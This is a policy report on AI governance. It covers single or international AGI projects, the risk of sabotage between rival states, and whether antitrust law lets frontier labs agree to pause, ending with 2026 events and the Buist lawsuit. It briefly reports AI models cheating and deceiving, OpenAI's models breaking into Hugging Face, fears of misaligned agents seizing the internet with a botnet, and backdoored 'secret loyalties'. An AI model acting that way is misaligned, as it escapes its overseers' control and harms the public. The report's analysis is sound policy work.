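| Manhattan Project | US government | US government | No explicit ban, but it takes the chips | Whoever the US government chooses | U.S.-China Commission |
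| MAGIC | Member states | Not specified | Training above 10²⁴ operations | Members share the benefits; vetted researchers do the work | Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 |
| Intelsat for AGI | Member states and investors | Members, by share; 52% American | Training above 10²⁷ operations without permission | Members, and outsiders that respect the rules | Forethought, 2026 |

### Should the West have one project?

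Other researchers at Forethought are more doubtful about merging. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, consider what would change if the United States merged its frontier labs or shut down all but one.

A single joint project would reduce racing within the West, since it would have no Western competitors. In Gan's race model, a lab without rivals would presumably be about as careful as several labs under a common speed limit. But Hadshar and Davidson think the gain could be modest, because teams inside the project might still race each other, and governments could reduce racing between separate labs through regulation.

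A merger would also end the rivalry that improves safety when labs expose each other's failures and compete for cautious customers. Hadshar and Davidson add that labs may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. They do not know whether these "races to the top" outweigh the races to the bottom, but they think the possibility makes having several projects less dangerous than it first appears.

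A single project seems clearly better for information security. Suppose each of five labs has a 10% chance of having its best model stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 41%, so a merged project could be four times as likely to be robbed as any one lab without increasing the overall risk. It would also have more money for security and probably government protection.

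Thieves would try harder and start earlier if a single project held all the best models. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect, and the government could provide strong security to several labs, or require it of them, without merging them. Hadshar and Davidson think that merging would probably protect models from weaker thieves but might not stop China, which has great resources and would want the models even more.

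The effect on the race with China is just as hard to predict. A country with a long lead has time to slow down when its systems become dangerous, so speeding up early could make the race safer later. If the United States were six months ahead and extended its lead to a year by pooling its labs' chips, it could spend six more months on safety testing and still keep its original lead.

That benefit disappears if China merges its labs too. Hadshar and Davidson also warn that Beijing might try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, and that a single project could be more bureaucratic and less inventive. A safety advocate might welcome the bureaucracy if China also slowed down. Even with a longer lead, the US might not use the extra time for tests, because a government that had merged its labs to beat China would find it politically hard to stop.

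By late 2026, the American labs' lead was only about three months on Raschka's index. They had stronger models that they hadn't released, so the true lead may have been longer. Still, a Western project that paused for six months could not count on being ahead when it resumed.

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentrated power. A merged project would control more resources than any single lab, and there would be no experts at rival labs, the people best able to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best models, because its customers could not switch to a competitor. It would probably also grow closer to the government, since a president can pay much closer attention to one project than to five. These changes would make it easier to use AI to stage a coup.

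The government could limit the damage by requiring the project to share its models with companies, publish its risk assessments and stay out of politics. But it could also repeal those rules, whereas a lab with competitors has to sell its models to survive. Forethought's researchers had not seen a plan that came close to explaining what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances.

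Overall, they consider the effect of merging "very unclear". Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they say they could easily be wrong. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field put it, and they haven't modelled how that risk compares with the danger of dictatorship.

People who agree about what a merger would do can still disagree about whether to have one, if they start with different estimates of the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Suppose merging reduced that risk by a fifth but made a dictatorship five percentage points more likely. The risk of catastrophe would fall by two points for someone who started at 10% and by ten points for someone who started at 50%, so only the second person would see a reduction larger than the added risk of dictatorship.

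Some people want to design a good merger now because they expect one anyway. Hadshar and Davidson agree that a good merger would be better than a bad one, but doubt that one is inevitable. If AGI brought in more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. The government could work with several companies through contracts, as it does in defence. It could also stop the leader from getting too far ahead by making it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

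### One project for pre-training only

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest centralising only part of the work. One project would do all the frontier pre-training, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data. The project would test the resulting models for safety but sell nothing to the public. Several private companies would adapt models close to the project's best and compete for customers. The design resembles Sitaraman's idea of barring firms from owning several layers of the industry at once.

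Customers would avoid much of the harm of an ordinary monopoly. A hospital that disliked one company's medical assistant could switch to another, and competition would limit the companies' markups. The project would have no products of its own to favour, and rules could keep it from spending money on lobbying. Western developers would also stop racing to pre-train ever larger models.

However, the companies would all depend on one supplier. Unless regulators controlled its terms, as they do for electricity grids, the project could overcharge the companies or cut off one whose owner had annoyed the government. A secret loyalty planted during pre-training might carry over into every company's products. The project's staff would also have the strongest models before anyone else, so the design would do little to prevent a coup from inside the project.

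The line between pre-training and later work has also become harder to defend. Goldstein and Salib argue that labs now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Companies allowed to do unlimited reinforcement learning would still race to build more capable models, but if only the project could do it, they would have little left to compete on except price and packaging.

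### MacAskill's case for an international project

MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project to an American government project, regulated private companies or a project led by the United Nations. He thinks most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on AGI combined with limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. The monopoly would let the project slow down during an intelligence explosion. He thinks even a few months' delay could be extremely valuable then, because AI systems would be doing much of the safety research.

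Shared control is meant to address the danger that Hadshar and Davidson fear most, because each member would worry that the others might overpower it and would therefore insist on checks. MacAskill also argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators. A leader who did could use a purely national project to seize power, but in a joint project, that leader would have to get past all the other member countries.

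He has since become less sure. He now thinks an intelligence explosion driven by software alone may be milder than he expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives may lead companies to solve the alignment problem. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. He also worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. Most of the series came from research that Forethought does not plan to continue.

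The United States might not agree to share control. MacAskill suggests persuading it with both rewards and threats. By joining, it would share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. If it refused, chip-making countries could withhold equipment such as the Dutch lithography machines, or allies could build a rival project, as four European countries did when they founded Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look far-fetched today. He thinks governments would behave differently if they knew AGI was close, but by then they might have only months to negotiate a treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside the political feasibility of MAGIC.

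An international project could also slow safety research along with other AI research. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one central laboratory. They would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each choosing its own scientific direction, though a network would be harder to secure.

Secrecy creates a more basic problem, because it is hard to see how the public could oversee MAGIC under the proposed rules. The project would keep its most sensitive computers off the internet, monitor its scientists' private lives, and threaten anyone who leaked secrets with prison. It would vet research before sharing it even with scientists from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from 1942 to 1946 although about 130,000 people worked on it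 at its peak. That precedent is encouraging for security, despite the Soviet spies at Los Alamos, but much less so for democracy, since voters couldn't object to a programme they didn't know about.

The host country might also seize the project. MacAskill would put half the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. Each founder would have a switch that could shut down the data centres, and one part of the encrypted weights, so that no single country could take a finished model. These are serious safeguards, but an American government that took over the data centres on its territory would still have half the chips, and perhaps the researchers who knew how to train a replacement. MacAskill suspects that the American government would reject the shutdown switches. His fallback is to let each founder destroy only its own share of the chips, which would leave the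 American half intact.

### The danger of sabotage

A rival state might try to stop the project before seeing how well it was governed. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would have strong reasons to do so, because it would see an American crash programme as a threat to its survival whether the programme succeeded or failed. If the Americans kept control of a superintelligence, they could dictate terms to China, and if they lost control of it, everyone would be in danger.

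A rival country could begin by spying on a crash AI programme, then have insiders or hackers quietly damage the training process. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Putting the chips underground would take three to five times as long as building normal data centres, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still not keep out hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect a crash programme to end in extreme escalation between the two countries and, in the worst case, human extinction.

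A rival could also sabotage a private lab that seemed close to superintelligence. A merger makes the problem worse because it gives the attacker one target instead of several and makes the government's intentions plain. Beijing might regard Anthropic and OpenAI as companies selling software, but it could hardly see a national project to build superintelligence that way.

Deterrence is also limited because a country can sabotage only what it can find. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that data centres are visible from space and that computing power is a good guide to a model's abilities. Kaplan's figures cast doubt on both assumptions, for the same reason that they suggest a compute cap would be hard to enforce. Both sides rely heavily on the history of the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026) objects in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

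China would have less reason to attack a project it helped run. Hausenloy and colleagues want the United States and China to champion MAGIC together. MacAskill would let China buy shares, but not enough to come near the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. He says his plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI", which helps it win support in Washington but probably not in Beijing. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise MAGIC for depending on a worldwide ban, because they expect countries to cheat on any ban that nobody can verify.

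### Later proposals in 2026

The idea of merging the labs came up again in the industry in October 2026. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman had told OpenAI's employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), one proposal was to combine OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In another, the first company to build AI that could improve itself would use the money it earned to "melt" everyone else's chips.

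A three-way merger would stop the race between the leading American labs, but without new rules their shareholders would control the merged company. The second idea would create a single project without anyone's permission. An antimonopolist would worry about these two plans more than any of the other plans for a single developer.

The Trump administration has so far moved towards supervising the labs. On October 4, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence would lead a new body that also included the vice president and the treasury secretary. The Information described the administration as setting up its first system for policing "superintelligence" developers. Such a system would bring the labs closer to the intelligence services but leave them competing with one another.

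The government has also brought rival companies together for scientific work. By July, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Energy Department that uses AI to speed up research across 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). By October, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to its consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). These pledges equal about 0.3% of Parekh's figure for Anthropic's compute commitments alone, so they hardly affect the race to build better models.

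Scientists have also used the CERN comparison. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) called for an institutional response from researchers after a controversy over how OpenAI had obtained and released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Miotti, who helped write the MAGIC proposal, took a harder line in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), which urged governments to prohibit superintelligent AI before another warning shot. Like the ban that Leahy and Alfour want, this would rule out even a single joint project.

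### Public ownership and the antimonopoly objection

Some critics of the companies would prefer a public monopoly to private competition. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman argued in October 2026 that a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to oligarchs. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend a milder step, government stakes in major companies. They say these stakes bring civic benefits that critics overlook. A stake would give the public some of the profits, and perhaps some influence, without reducing the number of developers.

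In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution brings misguided calls for central management or state ownership in the name of goals such as safety. His objection resembles Bork's argument that a government strong enough to control big business becomes a danger itself.

Someone in the antimonopoly tradition could support or oppose a single joint project. Public provision is one of the tradition's accepted tools, and a follower of Theodore Roosevelt might be content with a single project that answered to elected officials. Public ownership would remove two of the tradition's main complaints, that private owners make decisions that belong to citizens and that they use their profits to buy political influence. It would not satisfy a Jeffersonian, who distrusts big government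 as much as big business.

MacAskill's plan would only partly satisfy even the Rooseveltian demand. Private companies would still develop the AI, and investors would share the profits. The nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population, and MacAskill acknowledges that his plan underrepresents most people. He defends this as the best feasible option, assuming that the United States is essential to the project and would not accept less influence.

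Voters put up with ordinary public monopolies partly because they can remove the politicians in charge. If a city's water is bad, its residents can elect a new mayor, and the water company can't help the old one stay in office. A project that controlled AI able to replace soldiers and officials could help a government stay in office against voters' wishes. Public ownership therefore answers the anti-monopoly objection only if the checks on the project would survive a government determined to remove them.

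MacAskill tries to leave room for correction by making his treaty temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But if the intelligence explosion went as he fears, the country that ran the project from day to day could by then be powerful enough not to need the others' agreement.

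## Whether antitrust law lets rival labs agree to slow down

Rival labs could slow down together without merging or handing their work to a joint project. A common speed limit would leave every competitor in business, and in Gan's race model it lowered the risk of catastrophe far more than removing one lab did. Antitrust law would not prevent a government from imposing the limit, but labs that agreed on it among themselves might violate section 1 of the Sherman Act.

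### Why an agreement to produce less is suspect

Section 1 bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would outlaw many ordinary contracts, so courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

Courts decide most cases under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. If two drug companies shared a laboratory and agreed to sell any resulting medicine jointly, a court would ask whether either could have developed it alone. Under the per se rule, a court condemns the agreement without considering the companies' reasons. This rule covers a few practices that almost always hurt customers, such as fixing prices, dividing up markets and limiting output. For example, bakeries that agree to bake half as much bread can charge more for it without discussing prices.

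An agreement between labs to stop training or releasing models looks like a limit on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits under the per se rule. The plan in that case limited how many college football games could be televised. The Court considered the colleges' reasons anyway, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some rules, but still struck the plan down.

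Labs would struggle to use the sports exception, because a football team needs an opponent to play, while Anthropic can release a model whatever OpenAI does. Felstead notes that the Court also left room for arrangements that judges have little experience with. This option is more promising, since judges have hardly ever seen an agreement that takes effect when an AI model fails a safety test.

Antitrust law can treat a temporary pause more harshly than a permanent merger. If the two leading labs merged, they could at least try to persuade a court that customers would benefit, but if they agreed to pause for six months, a court might refuse to hear their justification. The usual explanation is that a merger may combine two firms' skills into something more productive, whereas a bare agreement to produce less gives customers nothing, though safety advocates would say that a pause gives everyone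 time.

Besides federal regulators, state attorneys general and customers can sue labs, and customers who win can collect three times their losses. Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in about $151 billion a year by late 2026. If a six-month pause let them overcharge by 1%, their customers would lose about $750 million and could claim more than $2 billion. The chatbot subscribers in the lawsuit Huamani reported already allege an illegal slowdown agreement.

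### The engineers who argued that competition was dangerous

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society barred its members from bidding against one another on price. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

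The Court reasoned that Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act and that judges could not reverse that choice for one profession, so it did not need to decide whether cheap engineering was safe. This makes a pause harder for the labs to defend, because they would have to say that rivalry makes developers careless. That theory of race dynamics is very close to the engineers' argument.

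Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that a court might be more lenient about frontier AI because the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the labs. The second reason is a weak distinction, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. The scale of the danger is a real difference, but the Court's objection was about who may decide that competition is too dangerous. A greater danger gives Congress a stronger reason to act, but it doesn't necessarily give judges a reason to do so.

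A better distinction may be how closely the restriction fits the danger. The engineers banned price competition on every project, however simple. A pause that applied only to models that had failed a test for, say, help with biological weapons would be much narrower. That might persuade a court applying the rule of reason, but the labs would first have to avoid the per se rule.

### From shared research to a binding pause

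Most safety cooperation carries much less antitrust risk than a pause. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold agreements between labs to share research, tell one another about accidents or test one another's models, because none of this stops a lab from selling anything. The labs would have to avoid discussing prices or release dates.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but only on those already available to the public. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks they may have feared that sharing unreleased models would draw regulators' attention. The fear has some basis, because a lab that examines a rival's next model could learn a lot about the rival's commercial plans.

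Company lawyers are even more cautious. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He said that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, which is training a model on the answers of another developer's model.

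Common testing standards also carry fairly little antitrust risk if each lab remains free to decide what to do with the results. The risk rises if the labs promise not to release models that fail, or write a standard that shuts out competitors. For example, a rule that every developer must be able to cut off dangerous users would exclude everyone who publishes open weights.

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and the other developers stop work on similar models. Nobody publishes related research in the meantime. Work resumes once the developers have studied the danger, added precautions and met agreed safety thresholds.

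Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each. In the voluntary version with the least legal risk, labs promise nothing and pause only because of public pressure. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a lab that decides on its own to stop faces little legal risk.

In another version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor. If one lab's model fails a test, the auditor notifies the others, whose contracts oblige them to stop work on similar models. No lab has promised anything directly to another, but one lab's failure still reduces its rivals' output. Felstead thinks the labs could make a plausible case for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and the tests left it no discretion.

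A direct contract between the labs to slow down carries the most antitrust risk, because they would be promising one another to limit research and supply. If a law required them to pause, obeying it would not violate antitrust law.

OpenAI's old promise to step aside for a rival shows how small the difference between a lawful and a suspect arrangement can be. Felstead points out that OpenAI could lawfully have decided on its own to stop competing. But it had also promised to assist the rival. The rival would presumably have had to accept that help, which would have created an agreement between the two companies.

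### What makes a pause work also proves an agreement

Felstead's central point is that a lab's lawyers would object to the features of a slowdown agreement that its safety researchers need. A lab won't stop unless it trusts its rivals to stop too, so it wants a firm commitment, inspections, a penalty for cheating and a duty to report failed tests. In court, the commitment would show that the labs had an agreement, and the other three would help establish its terms.

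Like a pause, a lasting cartel needs some way to catch and punish cheats, because each member gains by secretly selling more than its share. A judge looking only at how a well-designed pause is monitored and enforced might find it hard to distinguish from a well-designed cartel. They differ in purpose, but a judge applying the per se rule must ignore that difference.

Labs might be able to restrain one another without an agreement, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sometimes do. Felstead cites *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) to show that courts do not treat such tacit coordination as a violation of section 1. It works best when firms can see what their rivals are doing, so a law that made every lab disclose its large training runs could let labs partly verify one another's restraint without a contract. But labs that bargained through public statements would give plaintiffs some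 evidence of an agreement.

### Legal routes to a slowdown

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests. His claim is more plausible for research and testing than for a binding pause, as a comparison of the main routes shows.

| Route | Could it cover a binding pause? | Would it protect labs from customers' lawsuits? |
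|---|---|---|
| Each lab slows down on its own | No | Mostly, since there is no agreement |
| Joint petition to the government | No, only the request | Yes, for the request |
| Research venture or standards body | Probably not | No, but it can limit damages |
| Business review letter | Possibly | No |
| New agency guidelines | Possibly | No |
| Narrow exemption | Yes | Only if the labs prove their defence |
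| Statutory duty to stop | Yes | Yes, for obeying the law |

A lab can legally slow down on its own, but doing so may only give the lead to a rival. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every lab to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused.

Antitrust law also lets labs lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), when it protected a campaign by railway companies for laws that would hurt trucking companies, even though the railways wanted to damage these competitors. Antitrust law therefore does little to prevent regulatory capture. Yandle's bootleggers, for example, could lobby for Sunday closing laws as long as they didn't agree among themselves to close.

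The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and to standards bodies when they develop standards. If the participants notify the government, anyone who successfully sues them can recover only actual damages, not triple damages. The act would cover labs that signed a contract to develop safety tests together, but its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the sale or supply of products. Felstead suggests an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review.

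### Letters and guidelines

A lab can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says how it would respond to a plan. The department may say that it doesn't intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to state its intentions. Even a favourable letter describes only the department's present intentions. Felstead wrote in 2025 that labs had apparently never asked for one, perhaps because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off.

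Just Security's article objects that these reviews often take months. The delay is a serious problem when researchers at two labs discover the same dangerous flaw and need to talk that day. It matters less for a planned slowdown, which would take months to negotiate anyway. If labs badly want to pause together, their failure to request a review suggests that antitrust law may not be the only obstacle.

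The agencies could reassure many companies at once by issuing guidelines. Their 2000 guidelines described "safety zones" for cooperation the agencies would presume lawful. One zone covered partners with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it.

Felstead doubts that either zone would help frontier labs. Changing the numbers would not fully solve the problem. The agencies could tolerate this kind of cooperation because enough other companies would keep competing, and that competition would make a pause fail.

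The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and in February 2026 opened an inquiry into replacing them. The Justice Department asked for comments on subjects such as algorithmic pricing and data sharing. Several respondents also raised AI safety, including the Mercatus Center, which wanted clearer guidance on standards and safety testing. The agencies were still working on the revision in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

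New guidelines would show how federal officials plan to enforce the law, but they would not stop customers or states from suing. The agencies faced a similar problem with cybersecurity. In 2014 they announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about hackers, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an explicit exemption the following year.

### What the antitrust experts said

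In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether labs that agreed to slow down for safety needed special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption and many would welcome guidance, but it quotes individual answers instead of giving a count.

One expert thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but wanted the agencies to answer requests for advice promptly. The same expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another opposed an exemption, saying the main developers had shown that their incentives don't protect the public, and preferred regulation that sets the rules in advance. At least one respondent thought any explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance, to avoid a slippery slope.

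Another respondent doubted that agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition, citing the engineers' case. The respondent also worried that officials who accepted safety as an excuse would soon have to consider every other fashionable social goal. The first objection exposes a weakness in the panel's preferred answer, agency guidance. If courts won't count safety as a benefit under the rule of reason, the agencies can promise not to challenge a pause, but they can't make it legal.

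### A narrow exemption

Congress could change the law for safety agreements without exempting the labs from antitrust law in general. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed this in July 2026 with the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Their bill would let companies share information about serious AI dangers, including weapons development, loss of control and AI that improves itself. It would also let them agree to delay training or release.

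*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors helped develop the proposal, illustrates how the second power might work. The government asks labs for 30 days to examine a new model before release. Several labs might be willing to allow more time, but each would fear losing customers if it waited alone. Under the bill, they could agree on a longer period.

Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before starting a joint delay, and explain the danger and the scope of the restriction. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the danger. The bill defines this as no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to meet this burden of proof, or if the agreement seemed likely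 to increase the dangers overall.

The test of purpose is strict, perhaps too strict to reassure labs much. Anthropic's restriction on helping people build rival models served both safety and its own business, and many pauses would do the same. A leading lab, for example, has a commercial reason to prefer a pause that stops everyone where they are. The labs would also have to prove their purpose in court, so the bill would improve their chances of winning a lawsuit but would not prevent one.

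In other respects the bill is loose. The labs would have to give notice but would not need permission, and the bill sets no time limit on a delay. The department would have to keep the notice confidential. If the labs proved their purpose, the attorney general could not stop the agreement merely because it harmed competition too much. An antimonopolist would find Felstead's proposed exception easier to accept because it includes transparency, a time limit and review.

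Senator Adam Schiff's office lists Google and Encode among the supporters. Encode wants to prevent extreme concentrations of power, yet it supports letting a few powerful companies agree privately on when to hold back a product. These positions may be consistent, since the agreement would limit what the companies could do. But outsiders would know little about how the companies were using the exemption.

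The president may already have a similar power. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions it as a subject for further research. A slowdown under this law would need the president's approval, which would give the government more influence over the labs.

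### A duty to stop

Felstead considers the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term, to be a statute requiring developers to stop when a model crosses specified danger thresholds. Labs would then be obeying a law instead of an agreement, and the law would also bind any lab that refused to cooperate. Congress would be making the choice between competition and safety that the Supreme Court declined to make in the engineers' case.

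The same duty could become a barrier to entry if its thresholds or tests were badly designed. But the labs could not change its terms in private, and newcomers could challenge an unfair rule in court or lobby to amend it. An antimonopolist who distrusts the companies more than the government would therefore have good reason to prefer a legal duty to an exemption, even if both slowed the labs by the same amount.

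### How European law differs

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, including agreements to limit "technical development", which would seem to cover a pause. But companies can defend even a serious restriction if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition. American labs have no equivalent defence under the per se rule.

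A pause could still fail that test. The labs would have to persuade a court that delaying a model can count as progress, and a more complete pause would make it harder to show that competition remained. In a 2021 article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield argued that cooperation between AI developers can conflict with EU competition law, but that careful design can reduce the conflict.

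Europe's top antitrust official sees competition as a way to reduce the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The EU also relies less on agreements between labs, because the AI Act already imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observes that much of what Amodei wanted became law in Europe in August 2025. These duties do not set a common limit on the pace of development, so labs that wanted one in Europe would still need another law or an agreement they could defend under antitrust law.

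## The labs' 2026 proposal to slow down together and the response

American labs began discussing a joint slowdown in public on June 4, 2026, when Anthropic said it would probably slow down if its rivals did too. Felstead's article on whether labs can lawfully pause replied to that offer. By September the heads of four competing labs had endorsed a slowdown, and their customers had sued them for it. By December the two leading labs were arguing about how to measure a slowdown.

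### Anthropic's conditional offer

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. By May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

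These results don't show that AI can replace researchers. Anthropic says people are still much better at choosing what to work on, and that counting lines of code exaggerates how much more its engineers get done. But even partial automation can shorten the time between models, leaving safety researchers less time to study each one.

Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that if it stopped alone, another lab would take the lead. A joint pause would need labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another, and somebody would have to decide when it began and ended. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that secretly carried on could overtake the rest.

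The offer required little of Anthropic at the time, because it depended on an inspection system that nobody had built. Anthropic did promise to help develop one.

### The July statement

Employees of competing labs made a joint appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, on July 28, a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. More than 1,200 people signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

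The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any lab to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause.

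The statement was less independent of management than an employee petition usually is. Amodei signed it, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials, as Axios reported. The companies' leaders were therefore involved in the campaign well before September, though this does not make the signatories' fears less sincere. Labs may lawfully lobby together, so asking Washington for help carried little antitrust risk.

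Some politicians took the letter as a request for regulation, although its signatories had asked only for tools. *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) reports that the New Jersey Democrat endorsed the letter and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road".

### Amodei's September essay

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and said that the labs must slow how fast they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face breach, which he thought showed what a group of badly aligned AI agents might do once they were more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet,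 a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models cheat and deceive, so he expects researchers could use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the danger. He does not want labs to stop training altogether.

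He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

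Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei acknowledged that antitrust law could obstruct the second. He wanted the government to mediate between the labs, or at least issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

If that waiver covered only talks, it would not protect the labs in the second step, as soon as they agreed on anything that slowed them down.

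Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". To a safety advocate, this makes the plan realistic, since no lab will volunteer to fall behind. An antimonopolist would see an agreement among the leading companies to compete less while keeping their positions.

Three rivals publicly agreed with Amodei the same day: Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment to outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting work.

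### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes their case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, as unusual in relying almost entirely on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs have no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance.

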